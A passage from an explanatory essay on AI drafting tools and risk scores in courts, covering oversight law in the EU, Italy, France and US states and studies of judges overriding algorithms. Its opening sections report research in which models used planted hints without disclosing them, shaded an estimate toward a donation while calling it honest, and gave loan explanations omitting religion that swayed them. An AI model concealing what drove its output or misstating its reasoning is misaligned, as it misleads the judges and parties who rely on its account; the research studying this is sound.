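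The final answer, which is the part a judge reads, is less informative than the working text. Keyword counts found mentions of the hint in the working text about 87.5 percent of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6 percent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found large differences between models in the same data, with the mention appearing only in the working text in 19.6 percent of cases for one model and 94.7 percent for another. A court may not be able to get the working text. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI's reasoning models return only a summary of it, while Anthropic lets the customer choose between the full text, a summary and nothing.

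Some researchers think hint tests make the problem look worse than it is. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), eleven models received hints that they had to work out, such as an answer hidden in a sum. For every pairing of model and hint type, the model used the hint without mentioning it at most 30 percent of the time. That is better than in the earlier tests, but 30 percent is still high for a court, and models could stop disclosing hints if developers train them against a monitor that reads their reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which the hint influences many small steps without making any of them false. The written steps would then be real, but the reader would not know that the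 hint had influenced them.

Influences other than planted hints can also affect an output. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, adding that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, where an estimate below 40 million would trigger the donation, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its figure until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest in its summarised reasoning. Qwen models more often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good cause.

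Another test by Betley and colleagues is closer to weighing evidence. AI agents graded texts that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Every agent gave higher marks to texts labelled with the name of a more capable model, and the agents' reports mostly gave no sign that the labels had mattered. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. The researchers designed the tasks to reveal bias, and many of the effects were small. A judge should still hesitate to treat a draft's statement that it "gave no weight" to something as evidence that this is true.

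### Reasons a judge can check

Readers can check citations and quotations against their sources, though these don't describe what happened inside the model. If a draft for the tenant quotes a clause of the lease, an email and a line of the repair invoice, the judge can look up each one. In a test based on the entrance exam for Poland's public procurement appeal board, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes models that cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions. The paper's remedy was to let the model argue only from provisions and facts extracted in an earlier step, which also gives the reader a short list to verify.

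A defender of drafting tools can build on this to argue that courts need no view of the mechanism:

- The law asks a judgment to justify its outcome. It does not ask how the idea occurred to the judge.
- Anyone can check reasons against the file and the law without knowing who or what wrote them.
- If the reasons are sound and support the outcome, the outcome is justified, whatever produced it.
- A judge who has checked the reasons and agrees with them has made the decision.

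The first premise fits how appeals work, because a higher court reviews the text of a judgment, not the judge's thoughts. The second premise is right about what the text contains, but a reader can find an omission only by comparing the draft with the case file.

The third premise holds only when sound reasons support a single answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that in many disputes either answer is logically defensible, which is why the law gives the choice to a particular decision-maker. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's expert found nothing unsound in opposite answers to the same appeal. In such cases there are good reasons for both outcomes, and something else determines which reasons appear in the draft.

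A model's explanation can omit an improper factor that influenced its decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models decide on job, loan and university applications that differed in a single characteristic. In one loan case, Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of an application with identical finances but a different sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, explaining that the debt-to-income ratio was too high, and approved the other, explaining that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When religion changed the decision, the model's reasoning cited it only 12.4 percent of the time.

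Suppose the same thing happens in the deposit case. The draft finds that the photographs show damage, but it would have found ordinary wear if the tenant's emails had not mentioned a religious holiday. Every quotation is accurate, the precedents exist, and a careful judge could reach either finding. The judge checks the reasons, agrees and signs. All four premises appear to hold, yet the tenant gets 600 euros instead of 900 because of religion.

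The judge's agreement justifies the outcome only if the judge would have reached it without the draft. This fourth premise is the weakest, because a judge who has read a persuasive draft cannot easily know what they would otherwise have thought. The law accepts human judges' reasons even though they too have hidden influences, but the bias of a model shared by many judges does not average out across cases as individual judges' biases do.

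Irrelevant influences can also enter through the precedents. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) kept the file and the criteria the same and changed only the past cases shown to the model. One DeepSeek model's approval rate was about 26 percentage points lower when the facts of the past cases favoured approval than when they favoured refusal. The model may have judged each application by contrast with the stronger past cases. A judge could not detect this influence by checking that the precedents were genuine, because they all were.

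A court can detect such a tilt by rerunning the tool with only the religion, name or sex in the file changed and comparing the drafts, which nobody can do with a human judge. Neither a citation check nor the model's written reasoning reveals the tilt. One changed result proves little, since some models give different answers to the same file. Arcuschin and colleagues tested each characteristic on between 766 and 2,500 applications, so a few dozen closed cases would miss an effect of 3.7 points. Checking the reasons is enough where the law and the facts allow only one answer, but close cases need both checkable reasons and large paired tests.

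### Whether explanations help people catch errors

All of this assumes that people use explanations to find mistakes. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Among those without AI experience who saw a written explanation, 76.7 percent switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and 73.3 percent switched when they were right and the AI was wrong. Experienced users distinguished the two situations somewhat better, at 51.1 and 36.9 percent.

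Missing steps are especially hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave readers chains of reasoning with planted errors. When the error was an omitted step, readers overlooked it in nearly 60 percent of cases, and their average agreement with the conclusion was 4.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.21 for flawless reasoning. Such omissions are particularly serious for a judge, because a draft can leave out the landlord's best argument without saying anything false.

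*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of the AI's general competence and did not assess its content. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Pointing readers to evidence seems to work better. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that referred to specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people with more trust in a fact-checking tool agreed with it more often and used the underlying evidence less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This correlation doesn't show that making people distrustful would make them careful. Fact-checking and quiz questions are also very different from a lawsuit, where the judge knows the field and has to sign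 the result.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making the check part of the task, for example by requiring users to explain why a recommendation might be wrong before they can accept it. In the deposit case, the judge would have to write down the landlord's strongest argument before the software released the draft for signature. That would use up a few minutes per case of the time the tool was meant to save.

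## How the law keeps the decision with a person

The rules that keep legal decisions with a person vary in strength. The deposit case, in which the judge has a machine-written draft that awards the tenant 600 euros, can illustrate this. Having to write down the landlord's best argument before signing would make the judge do some independent thinking, but few laws require that much.

- A signing rule requires the decision to be the judge's in form. A judge who signs the draft unread complies.
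- A review rule requires the judge to check the draft before using it.
- A departure rule requires that the judge can reject or change the draft in practice, so neither the software nor the court's managers may stand in the way.
- A recording rule requires the judge to write down why they accepted, changed or rejected the draft.

The rules are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but a stronger rule does not always include the weaker ones. For example, a judge may be free to reject any draft but have no duty to read it.

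### Five abilities under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act contains the most detailed rule on departing from an AI system's output. The text as of July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, puts the main duty on the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while they use it. Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

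The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor how it works. A judge using the drafting tool should know, for instance, that it does worse on handwritten claims. Some faults show only across many cases. If an update makes the tool propose slightly lower awards for tenants, each draft will still look normal, and only someone who compares hundreds of them will notice. A court therefore needs someone to monitor the tool's output across cases, in addition to the judge who handles each one.

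The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act is especially concerned with systems that supply information or recommendations for a person's decision, which describes both the drafting tool and the risk score. It is less clear how a provider can comply, because an authority can easily check that a warning appears on the screen, but not whether a judge on the fortieth file of the day is still aware of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of the bias, design and context. A screen that shows finished prose above a signature button encourages the judge to accept the draft despite any warning, and the vendor can't reduce the judge's caseload.

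The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score labelled "high" may lead the judge to think that the burglar will probably reoffend, although according to the manual, police rearrest only 45 percent of people with his score. Displaying the percentage next to the label would help. In a draft judgment, the judge needs to see which sentences quote the file and which the model inferred from it.

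Point (d) covers human override in the narrow sense. It requires that the overseer be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The judge must therefore be able to open the deposit file without a draft, and to discard a draft after reading it. Software that let the judge choose only among three proposed awards would probably fail this test. Judges have less scope for reversal than, for example, a bank, which can undo a refusal the next day. A judge usually cannot reopen a judgment once the court has issued it, so in practice the power ends when the judge signs, and the landlord must appeal to have the judgment changed.

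Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system or halt it safely, with a "stop" button or similar control. This adds little in a single case, where the judge can close the draft, but it matters when a fault affects many cases. A court that finds a run of invented precedents needs a way to withdraw the tool from every judge at once without losing access to unfinished files. If the vendor runs the software on its own servers, the contract should specify who can withdraw the tool and how quickly.

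Article 14 does not oblige the judge to use these abilities, or even to read the draft. Legislators did require human review for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift that condition for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. No such condition applies to draft judgments or risk scores.

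A provider can still create something close to a review rule. Article 14 lets a provider build some oversight measures into the system and leave others to the deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* obliges deployers to take steps to ensure that they use a system according to its instructions. If the instructions tell judges to open every cited source before signing, the court has to organise its work so that they do. The strength of the rule depends on what the provider writes, and a provider selling a tool to save time has little reason to write instructions that slow its use.

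### Who may oversee the tool

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A judge has the authority to reject a draft, but a clerk who prepares judgments from the tool's drafts may not, for example if the court's managers want an explanation for every draft that a clerk discards. If the court assigned oversight to that clerk, it would have trouble showing that its overseer has the necessary authority. "Support" could reasonably include time, because a judge with five minutes per file cannot compare a draft with the exhibits, but the provision sets no minimum time.

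The 2026 amendments relaxed the more general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but they no longer have to guarantee a sufficient level, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). The article also notes that the stricter requirements of Article 26(2) remain. For legal tools, those requirements and Article 14 apply from 2 December 2027. The legislators did not tie that date to the publication of technical standards, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension.

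The Act's plainest statement about judges is in its preamble. Under Recital 61, AI can support the decision-making power of judges but should not replace it, and final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital imposes no duty, and the banned practices in Article 5 do not include fully automated judgments. Taken alone, the recital is also loosely worded, since "human-driven" could describe a process in which a person only starts the software and approves the result.

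### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

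Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under long-standing guidelines from European data protection authorities, having an employee approve the result is not enough to avoid the rule. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The person must therefore be able to depart from the system's result, and whether they used that power also matters.

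The CJEU rejected another argument for avoiding the rules on automated decisions in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had made no decision, because it only supplied a number to lenders, who then decided for themselves.

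The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The CJEU also reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in legal protection. OQ would then be unable to get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not count as the decision-maker, or from the lender, which would not know the formula.

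The reasoning carries over to legal tools easily enough. If judges sign nearly every draft that a program produces, a losing party could argue that the draft is the real decision and the signature a formality. There are obstacles:

- Criminal sentences fall outside the GDPR. Article 11 of the EU directive that covers them contains a similar ban on fully automated decisions, but the *SCHUFA* judgment did not interpret it.
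- Data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so the landlord would have to raise the argument in an appeal.
- National law can authorise automated decisions with safeguards. A country could, for example, let software issue undisputed payment orders and send any contested order to a judge.
- Somebody has to prove how strongly judges rely on the drafts, and courts may keep no record of it.

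Even with a record, a high rate of agreement is ambiguous. If judges sign 97 of every 100 drafts unchanged, they may be deferring to the tool, or those 97 drafts may have been right. *SCHUFA* left that question to the national court, which had a simpler pattern to assess because a low score almost always led to the same outcome.

Article 22 had not changed by early December 2026, though a proposal to amend it is pending. In November 2025 the European Commission published a "Digital Omnibus" on data protection, separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's duties. The proposal would have recast the right as a statement that automated decisions are permissible under certain conditions. Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted this change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the change's removal. The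 Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on the April compromise, confirms that the text keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions.

The May text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept one clarification, that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A phone company could then use a machine to refuse a customer whose application its staff could have assessed. The change would barely affect judges, who do not decide cases under a contract with the parties. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations on the final law can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position.

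### Italy and France

National laws address judges more directly. Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October of that year, reserves to the magistrate every decision on how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what ruling to adopt. AI tools used in the ordinary courts need authorisation from the justice ministry until the AI Act fully applies.

This rule requires more than a signature. An Italian judge who signs the deposit draft without reading it has arguably broken the rule, because the judge has not assessed the photographs or the invoice. But the law does not specify how judges should show that they did the assessment themselves. The landlord would see the same signed judgment, with a paragraph about the photographs, whether or not the judge had studied them.

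Article 47 of France's 1978 data protection act, as amended, bars courts from basing any decision that involves an appraisal of a person's conduct on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The next paragraph of the article, which covers other important decisions, forbids only those whose "sole" basis is automated processing. The rule for court decisions omits the word "sole", which suggests that a French court may not rely even partly on such processing when it judges someone's conduct.

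A French judge sentencing the burglar probably could not give the score of 7 as a reason. None of the four kinds of rule describes this, because the French ban depends on the kind of evidence, not on how the judge uses it. The ban prevents overreliance on a score more reliably than a duty of review does, but it also excludes a score that predicts better than the judge. It doesn't cover drafting tools unless they profile someone, and a judge who saw the score could still be influenced by it without mentioning it.

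### Virginia's statute and the bill it came from

In the United States, the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judicial officer or other responsible person to make all criminal justice decisions on pretrial release, prosecution, adjudication, sentencing, probation, parole, correctional supervision and rehabilitation. Nobody may make such a decision without "the involvement of a human decision-maker". Any use of an AI recommendation is subject to whatever challenges and objections the law already permits.

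The definition of an AI tool includes any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions. A points formula clearly qualifies. Even a formula whose weights officials chose by hand might qualify, although the AI Act probably doesn't cover that kind.

The statute's requirements are modest. The burglar's judge could comply by looking up the sentence that usually goes with a 7 and imposing it, because a human was involved and made the decision. The provision on challenges gives the burglar no new right, so he could object to the formula only on grounds that Virginia law already recognises. Defendants elsewhere, such as Loomis in Wisconsin, have had little success with such grounds.

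The original text of Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), which Delegate Hayes and four colleagues introduced in January 2025, would have required much more. A qualified person would have had to review and approve any AI recommendation before using it to make or inform a final decision. Decisions on pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole could not have relied solely on a recommendation without documented oversight. The documentation would have had to include the recommendation and the decision-maker's reasons for accepting, modifying or rejecting it.

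Under that text, the burglar's file might have contained a note like this: "Score 7. Modified: two points reflect his age, which I treat as a reason for leniency." A defence lawyer could have used the note on appeal, and would at least have learned that there was a score. Under the enacted statute, the judge can consider the score without mentioning it.

The bill also required judges to give reasons whether they accepted or rejected a score. If judges had to justify only departures from a score, agreeing would be less work and carry less risk, since no one could later blame a judge who followed the tool. Requiring reasons either way removes that advantage, although a judge can still accept a score in one stock phrase.

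The bill did not define "qualified". Its recording duty applied to decisions that relied "solely" on a recommendation, so a judge who also cited the criminal record could have claimed that no documentation was needed. The version Virginia enacted requires less, but it covers more kinds of decision than the recording duty did, adding prosecution, adjudication, correctional supervision and rehabilitation.

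### Policies for American courts

Most American rules on judges' use of AI come from the courts themselves. On 31 July 2025 the federal judiciary sent interim guidance to all federal judges and their staff. The judiciary has not published the text, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised it in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley.

The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that users review and independently verify all AI output, and that they use "extreme caution" with novel legal questions, where models have less settled law to draw on. It reminds judges that they are accountable for work done with AI, suggests that they consider whether to disclose its use, and encourages courts to define the tasks for which people may use approved tools.

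This is a review rule in content, but the Administrative Office describes the guidance as "suggestions" and temporary guideposts. In Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, Judge Xavier Rodriguez of San Antonio said, "There are no standards right now," which is true of binding standards. The 94 federal districts run their own information technology, and Rodriguez helped found a consortium in which 325 judges exchange advice.

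The federal judiciary is preparing further AI guidance. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), relaying a September Reuters story, reports that the judiciary's AI task force has 24 members and is led by appeals judge Sidney Thomas. The task force had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations. The guidance may come within the following year and would then go to the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policymaking body. The issues include probation and pretrial services, whose officers prepare the risk scores that federal judges see, but the guidance described in the letter to Grassley was mainly about language models.

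The same article reports that three federal appeals courts use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against procedural and technical rules. According to Judge Jeffrey Sutton, the software does not refuse an appeal. Court clerks use its findings to tell the party what to fix, so after a false alarm the party may have to resubmit the filing but does not lose the appeal.

In New York's state courts, AI may never substitute for human judgment or decision-making. The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) describes this rule as part of an interim policy that took effect in October 2025 and applies to every judge and employee. They may use only generative AI programs that the court system has approved, must complete initial and continuing training, and must thoroughly review any generated content for accuracy and unfair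 bias.

Approval under the New York court system's AI policy means only that a program is technically safe, and judges can still forbid their staff to use it for a particular task. The first list of approved tools included ChatGPT, although the policy describes general-purpose AI programs as unsuitable for legal research and writing. *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (Wang, 2025) reports that employees may use only the free version of ChatGPT and may not enter confidential or private information into any program that the court system does not manage.

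A judge can check a citation or a date, as the New York policy expects. The duty to check for bias is harder to meet because bias rarely shows in a single draft.

California's rules on generative AI are stricter for a judge writing a staff memo than for a judge writing a ruling. Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court required courts that permit generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. The policy must require users to take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct errors in it. It covers court staff in all their work, but judges only in tasks outside their adjudicative role. A separate standard, which consists of recommendations, applies when judges use AI to decide cases. The reason is presumably judicial independence, which makes court administrators reluctant to dictate how judges reach decisions.

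The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, is more welcoming. It allows judges, clerks, lawyers and litigants to use AI if they comply with legal and ethical standards, and requires them to review generated content thoroughly before submitting it in a court proceeding. Judges remain responsible for their decisions whatever technology they use. However, Judge Nichole Patton told Law360 that judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago, had not yet received clearance to use AI tools and that nobody knew whether any judges there were using them.

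### Where each rule falls

The table classifies each instrument by its strongest requirement. The AI Act and the GDPR do the most to protect a person's power to depart from an AI system's output, while American court policies focus on review.

| Instrument | Kind of rule | Force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Recital 61 | Signing | Guides interpretation |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Departure | Binds providers and deployers from December 2027 |
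| GDPR, Article 22 | Departure, and the involvement must be meaningful | Binding, with three exceptions |
| Italy, Law 132 of 2025 | Signing, with named tasks reserved to the judge | Binding |
| France, data protection act, Article 47 | Bars personality profiles as a basis | Binding |
| Virginia's 2025 statute | Signing | Binding in criminal justice |
| Virginia's bill as introduced | Review and recording | Never became law in that form |
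| Federal interim guidance | Review | Advice |
| New York's interim policy | Review | Binds judges and staff |
| California's rule and standard | Review | Binding outside adjudication, advice within it |
| Illinois policy | Review | Court policy |

No instrument in force fully requires decision-makers to record how they assessed a tool's output. Wisconsin comes closest. Under *Loomis*, a sentencing judge must explain the factors that independently support the sentence, but doesn't have to explain how they assessed the risk score.

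The kinds of rule also differ in how easy they are to enforce. An authority can check a departure rule by inspecting the software to see whether it lets a judge discard a draft. A review rule is harder to check because the judge reviews the draft in private. If the judge signs the deposit draft after thirty seconds, the landlord has no way of knowing. A recording rule produces a record that an appeals court or an auditor can read, and records from many cases would supply the figures that a *SCHUFA* argument needs.

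Judges have reasonable objections to recording their response to each of the software's drafts. It takes time, and hurried judges will reuse stock phrases. The notes could also expose deliberations that many legal systems keep secret, and might give the losing party points to attack on appeal. Having to respond to the software's proposal in every case makes that proposal the starting point, when a judge might prefer to begin from the case file.

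The court could avoid much of this work by having the software save the unedited draft, the time the judge opened it and the final text, and requiring written reasons only in cases selected for audit. The log would show which drafts judges changed but not why. It would also reveal judges' working habits, so the court's judicial leadership, not a ministry or vendor, would have to control access.

### An award drafted by AI

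Arbitration is a hard case for these rules because the parties choose their decision-maker. Two companies that can appoint a retired engineer to settle a dispute may ask why they can't appoint a program. Suppose a subcontractor claims 8,000 euros from a builder, both sides submit only documents, and an arbitration institution's language model drafts the award for a human arbitrator to sign.

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) introduced a service in which AI evaluates the claims and drafts an award in construction disputes that the parties submit on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can revise it and issues the final award. The AAA chose to give the arbitrator this role. The Federal Arbitration Act, which governs most commercial arbitration in the United States, does not expressly require a human arbitrator, but a court might still refuse to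 treat a fully automated decision as an "award" that it can enforce.

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, filed in April 2025, a consumer asked a California federal court to set aside an arbitration award because the arbitrator had allegedly relied on ChatGPT to write it. His lawyers argued that an arbitrator who hands over the decision exceeds the powers the parties gave him, which is one of the few grounds on which the Federal Arbitration Act lets a court set aside an award. As evidence, they cited the award's style, facts in it that were allegedly missing from the record, and the arbitrator's remark that he had used ChatGPT for other writing. With a saved draft and a log, the parties could have established whether he had used ChatGPT to write the award without having to analyse its style.

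European law gives the subcontractor more to rely on. The institution's drafting tool would be high-risk because the award binds the parties. If the tool came into use after 2 December 2027, the software would have to let the arbitrator reject the draft, and the institution would need an arbitrator with the competence and authority to do so. Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals, so it would help a self-employed subcontractor but not a company. A fully automated award might be lawful with the self-employed subcontractor's explicit consent, but the subcontractor could then ask for a human to intervene. A clause deep in an institution's standard terms is unlikely to count as explicit consent.

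In France, the arbitrator in a domestic arbitration must be a natural person, under Article 1450 of the code of civil procedure. An online arbitration service may not rely solely on automated processing of personal data. If it uses such processing, it must tell the parties and get their express consent. Italy's Article 15 covers magistrates, not arbitrators, but another provision of the same law limits members of the intellectual professions to using AI as support, which would probably cover a lawyer sitting as arbitrator. Virginia's statute and the American court policies do not apply to private arbitration.

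The parties' consent justifies some of this leniency. Two experienced companies that want a quick answer for 8,000 euros can accept a higher risk of error than a state may impose on a defendant. Consent is a weaker justification when a consumer or an employee agreed to arbitration in a standard contract, especially because courts enforce awards much like judgments but seldom correct an arbitrator's mistakes of fact or law. An error that an appeals court might catch in the deposit case could become final in arbitration, so a signing rule protects people least in the proceedings where court review is narrowest.

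Companies can write a stronger rule into their contracts. An arbitration clause could require the arbitrator to read the exhibits before opening the AI's draft, to keep the unedited draft, and to note in a sentence or two why they accepted or changed each finding. If a party later challenged the award, the court could compare it with the draft and read the notes.

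## What judges do when they can override

A judge's power to reject a draft improves the results only if the judge rejects the right drafts. The outcome depends on the tool's error rate *e*, the share *c* of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and the share *f* of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. After review, the error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a drafting tool gets 10 percent of small claims wrong, and the judges who review its drafts correct half of those errors. In 1,000 drafts, 100 are wrong, and 50 stay wrong after review. If the judges also make 3 percent of the 900 correct drafts wrong, they add 27 errors, for a total of 77. If they make 6 percent wrong, they add 54, for a total of 104, which is more than the 100 errors the court would have had if it had issued the drafts without review.

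If every change either corrects a wrong draft or spoils a right one, review helps only when more than half of the changes are corrections. That becomes harder as tools improve, because there are fewer wrong drafts to correct and more right ones to spoil. The table assumes that judges always catch half of the errors.

| Tool's error rate | Errors corrected in 1,000 drafts | Correct drafts judges can spoil before review does harm |
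|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| 10% | 50 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| 5% | 25 | 25 of 950 (2.6%) |
| 2% | 10 | 10 of 980 (1.0%) |

A judge who becomes more suspicious will change more drafts of both kinds, so *c* and *f* rise together. To raise *c* alone, the judge needs something the tool lacked, such as a witness's answers at the hearing or the time to compare the photographs with the invoice. Automation bias pushes both numbers towards zero, so the court's error rate approaches the tool's. Careless overriding can produce more errors than the tool alone. A judge who changed 10 percent of the drafts at random would correct 10 errors and add 90, raising the total from 100 to 180.

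The formula assumes that each case has a correct answer and that all errors matter equally. Neither assumption holds for many legal decisions, and courts rarely know their own *c* or *f*. Researchers have come closest to measuring *c* and *f* for risk scores, where they can later check whether a person was rearrested.

### Sentencing scores in Virginia

In July 2002 Virginia began scoring people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences when its sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison. The state wanted to divert the lowest-risk quarter to probation or a shorter sentence. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet for the judge, and a ticked box on its cover page marked the person as "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Judges had to give written reasons for going outside the guidelines, but they could ignore this recommendation without explanation because it only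 widened the range of permitted sentences.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first tested whether a recommendation for diversion affected sentencing. They compared people who scored just below the cutoff, and so were recommended for diversion, with nearly identical people who scored just above it. Those below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges took the score into account, but they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

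Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect of scoring by comparing how sentences changed for people who were eligible for it and for people who were not. Imprisonment did not fall among eligible people, because longer sentences for those with high scores offset shorter ones for those with low scores. There was also no robust sign that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges choose whom to imprison. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

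Much of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth raises the score because it is among the strongest predictors of reoffending, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. The *Online Appendix* to Stevenson and Doleac (2023) compares defendants who had the same score and recommended sentence and came before the same judge. Young defendants received sentences roughly 23 percent shorter than those of older defendants, and Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than those of other defendants.

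Whether these departures are errors depends on the purpose of the sentence. A judge who keeps a 20-year-old thief with a high risk score out of prison has overridden a prediction that may well be correct, but the sentence may still be right. The same reasoning does not justify the racial gap. Removing the judges' discretion would have removed both departures. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, full compliance with the recommendations would have raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, instead of the 4 points that actually occurred. According to the version they published in 2024, full compliance would also have reduced imprisonment overall.

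Two features of the Virginia system limit what the study can show about judges. Most felony convictions there follow guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the score while negotiating, so they probably made some of the overrides. The score was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.58, so judges lost little accuracy by ignoring it.

### Recommendations as cover in Kentucky

A risk score can influence a judge by giving them information or by letting them shift blame. Kentucky made it possible to separate these effects. Its bail judges could already see a defendant's risk level when, in June 2011, the state began recommending no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The way risk was calculated did not change.

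Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases, for which a new policy changed the advice to judges, with high-risk cases, for which the advice stayed the same. Lenient bail decisions rose by 50 percent. Part of that rise may have come from judges who had not looked at the risk levels until the policy told them to. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80 percent of cases, and that the recommendation alone increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points even among people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, whom a judge would have known to be low-risk without a score.

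Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame judges face for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders fits this account. A high score could only authorise a longer sentence, yet sentences fell overall after the state introduced the score, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from a political backlash. Elections have a similar effect but push judges towards detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed.

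Albright reports that Kentucky judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Two defendants who receive the same recommendation can therefore end up with different bail. A court that audited only the tool's output would miss this disparity, because it arises in the overrides.

### Bail judges against an algorithm

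Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied pretrial decisions in a US city where judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness.

The successful judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues collected details from the case reports. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, reports that better-performing judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before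 trial. The Angelova study covered only 62 judges, and only a handful were successful, so these patterns are suggestive at most.

The same review describes a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that supports a similar conclusion. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those at 48 percent. They were especially likely to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor. If the algorithm had made the decisions, crime could have fallen by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. Those gains would require that nobody override the algorithm, which is not the case in any court.

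### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

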